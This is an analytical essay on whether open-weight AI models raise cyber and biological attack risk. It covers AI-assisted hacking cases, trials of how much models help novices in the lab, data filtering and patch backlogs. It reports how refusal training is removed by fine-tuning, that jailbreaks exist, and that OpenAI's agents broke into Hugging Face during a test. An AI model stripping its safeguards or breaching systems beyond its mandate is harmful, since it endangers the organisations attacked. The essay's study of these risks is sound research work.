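*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes the July attacks on Asian organisations. OpenAI's own agents carried out the breach at Hugging Face during a test, so no criminal was behind it. The cause of some other incidents is still uncertain. For example, people have speculated that AI played a part in an October attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, but the Center for AI Safety notes that nobody has confirmed this.

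As far as public reports show, nobody had traced a damaging attack to GLM-5.3 by late November. DeepSeek's models appear in two of the cases, but the hackers may have paid DeepSeek for access instead of running private copies. If so, the open weights made no difference to those attacks, though DeepSeek's low prices and apparent lack of intervention may have. The public record does not identify the model used in the ARTEX cases.

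The evidence suggests that open-weight models have helped make routine break-ins cheaper and more common, mostly against ordinary websites and systems with weak passwords. No one knows how many of these attacks would have happened anyway with closed models or older hacking tools. No public evidence ties an open-weight model to a disaster.

### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in early autumn. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, yet more than a month after its weights came out there was little public sign that anything had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, in a pattern that looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". In his view, people who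 warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction, and it was turning out to be wrong.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert quotes three of the warnings he had in mind. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers with the model could draw on "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" covering nearly every program, and that "it would be chaos". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

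Some of these warnings are easier to test than others. Anthropic warned only that the harm "could" be severe, so a quiet autumn doesn't refute it. Wiblin's warning is about Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 tests it only to the extent that the two models are alike. Mowshowitz made the most specific claim, and events in October partly supported its first half. AI found serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on. But researchers with access to closed models found most of the famous ones, and the chaos fell mainly on the people who had to install the fixes.

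By 30 October Lambert largely stood by what he had written but was more nervous about it, and he said he was no expert on security. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change that would force the whole industry to work with software in a new way. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He now distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. He cited Epoch's Firefox attack as an example of how many things have to go right for an attacker before a flaw does any harm.

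His original argument has a weakness that his second thoughts do not fully address, which is that defenders had more time to prepare for a release in August than for a leak in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, selected defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In April those flaws were still undiscovered, and attackers could have found them first. A calm September would show at most that the world can cope with such a model after a few months of preparation.

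Two attackers were also active in September without the public knowing. The hacker with the Cairn agents had begun by the 25th, and Storm-0940 was already using ARTEX, but neither case became public until the second half of October. As far as anyone knows, neither involved GLM-5.3, but they show that a month without news is too short to tell whether attackers have started using a new tool. Similarly, the PHP Foundation's assurance that nobody had exploited its flaws held for only two days.

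Considerable evidence still supports Lambert. Hundreds of thousands of people could have downloaded GLM-5.3 without leaving a trace, yet power, water and payments kept working. Millions of attempts on the PHP flaws produced few confirmed break-ins. The leaders who sounded most frightened in October also had a commercial interest in the threat. In UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells models for finding flaws, doubted that the industry could fix every bug. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which sells protection from attacks, said it would feel as if the sky were falling. They may still be right, but the damage recorded by late November fits an acceleration better than a collapse.

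In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most cybercrime is not held up by any single task, so a private model that gives moderate help with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at writing exploits. He therefore thinks both sides of this dispute are wrong to focus on spectacular exploits. The autumn's attacks fit his account better than they fit the April warnings. The hacker who broke into 100 companies for $50 each needed persistence more than exceptional skill, and GLM-5.2, the model Saxe was worried about, had been free to download since June.

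## How much do older open-weight models add to biological and chemical attacks?

Biological attack is mainly a threshold harm, because a dangerous virus does not become harder to make when better models appear, and nobody can patch human bodies the way they patch software. Once an open-weight model can help someone produce such a virus, being six months behind the frontier makes it little safer.

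Vaccines are the closest equivalent to a software patch, but they take much longer to develop and deliver. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time. Companies can stop an attacker earlier by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Newer frontier models may help defenders by speeding up the design of vaccines and tests, but the benefit is far less direct than in software.

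Chemical attacks also have a fixed threshold, but the damage depends on how much of the chemical an attacker can make and spread, which is where Aum Shinrikyo fell short. An infectious disease, by contrast, can spread by itself. Most public research on AI and these weapons is about biology, and there is little evidence on chemistry.

Whether open-weight models have reached the threshold also depends on how much skill the user already has.

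### How dangerous could OpenAI make gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how much a skilled attacker could get the model to help with a biological attack. They assumed the attacker was a team that had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, which did little damage to its other abilities. They also trained it to research biological questions with a web browser, on material from experts and on exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols.

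OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. It had judged that its closed model o3 fell below that level. On OpenAI's four tests, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three and beat it by one point on the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely gets written down. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, the two models scored about the same.

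The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access, and it was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge. On most tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged the added risk to be small.

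The researchers gave only gpt-oss the special training. Its rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added. The researchers may still have underestimated how dangerous the model could become, because they used fairly little training material and simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need.

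Wallace and colleagues used extra computing power to have the model answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, but its scores did not improve. An older model can't make up for its weakness by repetition as easily in biology as in hacking. A hacker can try a hundred exploits and see at once which one works, but finding the right one among a hundred different answers about biology may take weeks in a laboratory.

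### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people instead of models. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory techniques, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

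The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
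|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The group with AI did slightly worse, but a difference of one person means almost nothing. More strikingly, both groups fell far short of the forecasts by the experts, who had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

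AI did seem to help with part of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

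Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Under their model, the chance that AI helped was about 86 per cent.

It is tempting to multiply this estimate across the tasks. Three tasks, each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, would make the whole sequence

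1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9

times as likely to succeed. But the researchers' own estimate for the sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI brought no gain in finished DNA assemblies, and help with the other two tasks is worth little to someone who is stuck on that one.

Even a modest increase in the chance of success could matter if success would be catastrophic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that beginners collectively have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills 10 million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI made success 1.32 times as likely, it would add an average of 320 deaths a year. The ends of the trial's interval correspond to 310 fewer deaths a year and 1,350 more. The trial's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the added harm is negligible or serious.

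A bigger trial would have narrowed that range. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against the very large effect that the experts expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, funded the trial. They were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

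#### Why last year's result matters for open-weight models

The participants used closed models, but the trial is now more informative about older open-weight ones. The closed models included o3, which the retrained gpt-oss roughly matched on biological tests. With their classifiers switched off, they were also more like a privately run copy of an open-weight model, which has no classifiers. If o3 and its rivals gave beginners only modest help, gpt-oss probably would too. The same may be true of the small models that run on a gaming computer, since one of the best of them scored between o1 and o3 on Epoch AI's general index.

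The trial is much less informative about the largest open-weight models of 2026, which are more capable than o3. A model that stopped making mistakes with DNA might remove the obstacle that held most participants back. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer such mistakes. People are also getting better at using AI.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials without attracting attention, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. It was harder in other ways, because the participants couldn't ask an expert for help, were not allowed to study the subject between sessions and had only eight weeks, while a determined group might spend years on the work.

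The trial also had no trained biologists, who may get more from AI because they can judge its answers, but who also need less help. In October 2001, someone posted letters containing a pathogen to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, although some experts doubt its case. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skills and laboratory he needed without AI. AI may make the most difference to people with some training, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses, but nobody has published a trial of this size with them.

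### Why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Models that do well on biology tests evidently don't make beginners competent in the laboratory. In OpenAI's study, the retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on written questions about the stages of a biological attack. But beginners with models of similar strength mostly failed to make a harmless virus, even in a laboratory that had everything they needed.

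Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests suit experts better than beginners. Specialists write the questions in precise technical language, and the model only has to answer them. Beginners must work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and decide what to do next. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to order the right ones.

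Much laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Participants had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, keep samples free of contamination and recognise healthy cells by sight. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants with AI thought it less helpful at the end of the trial than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

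The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. They might have needed more than the four hours of AI training everyone received. The tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Practised users may also get more help than the trial suggests.

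Test scores are still useful for ranking models. If an open-weight model scores no better than o3, the trial gives some reason to think it won't help beginners much. A model that scores far above o3 needs a new trial, because nobody knows how much better a model has to be before beginners start to succeed.

### What has changed with GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 appears well above the level OpenAI tested in gpt-oss. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Five months earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability. The main reassurance about gpt-oss was that it fell short of a model that was itself below High. That reassurance does not obviously apply to GLM-5.2, though general capability is an imperfect guide to biological skill.

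CAISI published no score for GLM-5.2's ability to help with biological weapons. The closest score it published is for FrontierScience, a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 79.5 for Opus 4.8 and 79.0 for GPT-5.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gaps could be due to chance. But the questions have short written answers, and the trial showed that such answers may reveal little about laboratory work.

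GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore have counted as a safeguard failure, even though it might have wasted an attacker's time. Well-known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but someone with a private copy doesn't need them.

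The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argued that GLM-5.2's lack of refusals shows that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". But the biological tasks all had legitimate uses too, and complying with a request that a vaccine researcher might make is weaker evidence of danger than complying with a plainly criminal one.

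These findings suggest that the best open-weight models of 2026 know more biology than the models in the trial and, unlike the closed models now on sale, do little to stop someone from using that knowledge. The findings don't show that a beginner with GLM-5.2 would succeed where the trial's participants failed. OpenAI's finding of small added risk is therefore best read as an estimate for one model in August 2025.

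### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, trained several small models of 6.9 billion weights on ordinary web text after removing documents on certain biological topics.

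The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms and let through any document that contained fewer than two of them. This took little computing power and cleared about 92 per cent of the documents. A small classifier then judged which of the rest were really about the unwanted topics. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had caught. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

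The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. On a stricter version of that test, they did no better than chance. The stricter version was necessary because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original, where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried, as an attacker might, to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary text, which quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison, did not restore the missing knowledge.

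The computing power for that attack, two H200 chips for about 17 hours, would cost roughly $100 to rent, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who got that far could easily continue. They think the text would be harder to obtain. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would take more expertise to assemble, though only one person would have to do it.

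#### Handing the model the missing text

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. An attacker could supply such passages by connecting a model to a search tool. The model could then help beginners by explaining difficult papers, since beginners in the trial often struggled to understand and apply what they found. It may add less for attackers who can understand the text without help.

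Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's processing of a topic, stopped the models from using such passages. It works best when combined with filtering. But all the defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

#### Has anyone repeated the result?

The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In a 2026 review of safeguards for open-weight models, Casper and colleagues cite further work in which filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and less well for a narrow topic or a general habit such as using offensive language. They add that a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text.

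Filtering gave less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and cut several biological datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biological tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same cuts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. A likely explanation is that half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything on the topic. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters for outsiders to check them.

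Nobody seems to have published a replication of the filtering result on a model as large as GLM-5.2. Larger models may learn more from the few documents a filter misses, so filtering that works on a model with 6.9 billion weights might not work on one with 753 billion. Strict filtering also removes harmless science, which a company that wants to sell its model to biologists would be reluctant to lose.

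Filtering is also limited because a single dangerous model is enough to enable an attack. If nine developers filter their data and a tenth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, attackers will use the tenth. Filtering could still delay the first dangerous open-weight model, and that delay might be valuable, but it would end once any developer published a sufficiently capable model without filtering.

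### Predictions about the first major attack

On 15 October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what caused it. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, explained some of its conclusions in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

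The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He reasons that a full set of safeguards can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly, while open weights have no equally reliable protection. He told the Harvard Gazette that Hugging Face now hosts about 15,000 models with their safeguards removed.

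The prediction is not specific to open-weight models, since it would also come true if the attacker used a carelessly guarded chatbot. Only an attack with a well-guarded closed model would clearly refute it. A cyberattack that caused a billion dollars of damage would also count, even if nobody died, so the prediction could come true without providing much evidence about biological attacks. Investigators might also never learn which model the attacker used.

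Casper is more uncertain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there has been less open research and no major incidents so far. He sees a credible risk of a major attack of some kind within months or a year or two, if not already. The trial gives some reason to place the risk of a biological attack toward the later end of that range, at least if the attackers are beginners.

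Past warnings about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction are a reason to be cautious about new ones. *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that in the two decades after the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorists experimented only with crude weapons that killed few people. It still argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let educated terrorists create pathogens that earlier groups could not. The article takes current warnings more seriously than the old ones because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. These leaders know their models well, but they also have commercial reasons to describe them as powerful, and their warnings cannot replace laboratory evidence.

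The available evidence on terrorists' use of AI points more to popular closed models than to open-weight ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that a researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and found that they had used major frontier systems to improve their tactics and conventional weapons. The article adds that US government investigators got viable plans for bombings and other attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This casts some doubt on the safeguards on even the leading closed models, although their developers have aimed some of their strictest filters at biology and chemistry.

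Casper points to one case that came closer to a chemical attack. People linked to the Red Fort car bombing in India had consulted AI models about making harmful chemical compounds. He did not say whether the models were open-weight. Nobody has publicly traced a completed biological or chemical attack to an open-weight model.

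## Do defenders have enough time before a capability becomes open, and can they gain more?

Defenders have only the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones, which for hacking skills in 2026 has been roughly four to seven months. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an *adaptation buffer*, because defenders can see from a few closed models what criminals will soon be able to do, and prepare. Four to seven months is long enough for a well-run software company to repair its own products, but too short for many of the organisations that use them to install the repairs, and far too short to prepare for a man-made epidemic.

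Toner argues that a rule about a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year because matching that capability keeps getting cheaper, while a rule about the frontier concerns only the few developers who can afford the largest computers. She imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

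Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, but she supports delaying it. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers hold back open equivalents of the newest models for a while, and that researchers get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that preparation can start sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what this preparation might involve. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to further damage. Refusal training and account bans act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes the model's spread as given and acts on the last three.

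Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can protect itself in three ways that still work once everyone has access to the model. It can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train its staff and limit who may open the files (defence), and it can plant false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are worth less (remedy). In the formula for expected harm, N × a × s × d, avoidance mainly lowers the number of people who try, defence lowers s and remedy lowers d.

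Bernardi and colleagues point to British roads, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. The reduction took decades, but defenders against AI misuse may have only months.

### What has to happen before the lag ends

Defenders have to learn that a capability exists, get access to a model that has it, repair whatever the model can attack, and get the repair to the slowest users. If these steps follow one another, the buffer is long enough only when

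t(learn) + t(access) + t(repair) + t(reach) < L,

where L is the lag. A good forecast shortens the first term, and some of the steps can overlap. For contested harm, missing the deadline is costly but not final, because defenders with better models can keep repairing things afterwards. For threshold harm, whatever protection people lack on the day the weights appear, they lack against everyone who downloads them.

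### Project Glasswing

The closest thing to a test of this condition began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on some tests, were released about 143 days later.

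The partners learned of the capability immediately, and many had been using the model for weeks before the announcement. Others had less time, under ten weeks from a warning on 22 June. That day, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

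Access also widened slowly. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the project's later extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. On 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Anthropic expanded the programme that lets other security teams apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

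Finding flaws was the fast part of the work. The partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical severity by 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

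Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May count of reports and fixes comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the latest count comes from Anthropic (2026). The August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside check by the security company VulnCheck.

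| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

So when GLM-5.3's weights came out, the software's maintainers had fixed fewer than 2 per cent of the possible flaws that Claude had found. Reports have also arrived much faster than fixes. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and learned of 532 more fixes, or 3.2 a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws with no known fix would take

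4,458 / 3.2 ≈ 1,390 days,

or nearly four years, even if Anthropic never reported another.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. Many of the flaws are also less serious than they first seemed. Garrity found that, among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent.

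Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in August, while its detailed ledger showed 202. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier suspects "something fishy" in the data and rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right about Mythos Preview, the buffer was shorter than 143 days, because attackers could already find many of the same flaws with commercially available models.

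An attacker with GLM-5.3 does not have Anthropic's list and would have to find each flaw again. Different people do sometimes find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them, presumably because someone else had noticed them first.

The delay is mostly due to a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software. Several told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, companies using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. Funding maintainers might therefore gain defenders more time than a better model would. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with the $100 million it offered in free use of the model.

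### How long users take to install a fix

A fix protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's count of fixes does not measure how many have done so. The best general evidence comes from Verizon, the American telephone company, which studied more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to repair a flaw completely was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. Organisations had most reason to fix the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as under active attack, but on average they had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of these, down from 38 per cent. The data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they predate the surge of AI-discovered flaws in 2026.

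If the number of exposed organisations halves every 43 days, the share still exposed *t* days after the fix appears is

2^(−t/43).

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's May update. If the model found a flaw on the first day of the project and the fix took two weeks, organisations had 129 days to install it before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and one in eight would still have been exposed. If the fix took 90 days, the usual limit before the finder publishes the details, organisations had 53 days to install it, and 43 per cent would still have been exposed. They had less time to install fixes for flaws found in June or July.

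The real figures are probably worse, because if the number of unrepaired flaws halved at a steady rate, few would remain for long, and Verizon found many that did. The lag before a capability becomes open is just about long enough for well-staffed companies to make their repairs, but other companies don't finish in time.

The length of the lag makes no difference for a device that never receives updates. The cheap cameras and routers that Mirai infected would be no safer with a lag of four years than four months. Their owners can replace or disconnect them, and internet providers can sometimes block the attacks. Networks that get updates late can gain some protection from measures that don't depend on any particular fix. Anthropic's update recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs.

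### Vaccines and DNA screening

Biological defences take even longer. The Covid-19 vaccines, though developed unusually fast, took longer to win approval than the current lag between frontier and open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects defence against an engineered virus to be a "multi-year operational task" in the best case. He cites the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines.

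A software company can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, but scientists can't make a specific vaccine for a virus they have never seen, so preparations during the buffer have to be general. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, drugs that work against many viruses, and the capacity to make new vaccines quickly. A government could buy masks within a few months, but nobody can promise a broad antiviral drug by a particular date.

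Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the quickest of the useful measures. A supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who is buying. This works equally well whichever model the customer used, so it suits a threshold harm. The software exists, but making suppliers use it is a political task. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI included screening rules, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, by which time the argument over the rules had lasted longer than the lag between frontier and open models.

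The start of the biological buffer is also hard to date. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer had already begun. Hong and colleagues later found in a laboratory trial that mid-2025 models helped beginners much less than experts expected. Defenders may therefore have had more time than Toner thought, but without a trial of the stronger 2026 models, nobody knows how much is left.

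### Do defenders need open models too?

Delaying open models would also delay the defenders who use them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attackers' code with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

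Later that month, a group of companies published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. The Trump administration had been considering action after the release of Kimi K3, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An early copy of the letter has 25 signatories. The number soon reached 77, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

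The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, and Hugging Face distributes the models.

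Amodei replied on 27 July. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. But he disputed the signatories' central claim and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. He wanted to settle the question by requiring tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if rules slowed its open rivals, though his proposal would cover its own models too.

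Tests can't fully settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, because they measure what a model can do and the answer also depends on who uses it. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Verizon's 43-day figure supports his point about speed. He thinks companies should not publish dangerous capabilities openly at all.

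The Hugging Face case is still good evidence that closed safeguards can fail defenders in an emergency. But Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, and few other victims could have done the same. It also used a model that had been public for weeks, so the case does not show that developers should publish a more dangerous one immediately. Anthropic's programme for verified security teams is another remedy, but only if a company applies before it needs help.

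The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks open-weight models are the least serious of AI's risks because the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory. The Hugging Face intrusion began with closed models in a test. That is a good reason to watch the laboratories, but data theft is just as harmful when the thief uses an open-weight model.

### Testing before release

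A test can inform the decision to publish a model's weights only if it is completed before they are published. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Defenders learned from the results what to expect, but the assessment came too late to affect the release.

Testing an open-weight model properly also takes more work. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers measure what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning and editing its weights, and that auditors get full access to the model. They also recommend repeating the tests after any important change in training, tools or method of release. But a test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. Testing also does nothing about a developer who refuses to take part, which is why Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China.

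### Delays and staged release

A two-week delay, like Z.ai's with GLM-5.3, protects about a fifth of the organisations still exposed to a flaw if their number halves every 43 days:

1 − 2^(−14/43) ≈ 0.20.

For a flaw that took 90 days to fix, a short delay in releasing the weights would usefully cut the share of organisations still exposed at release from 53 to 43 per cent. A three-month delay would protect about three-quarters of those still exposed, but only if no competitor published a similar model in the meantime.

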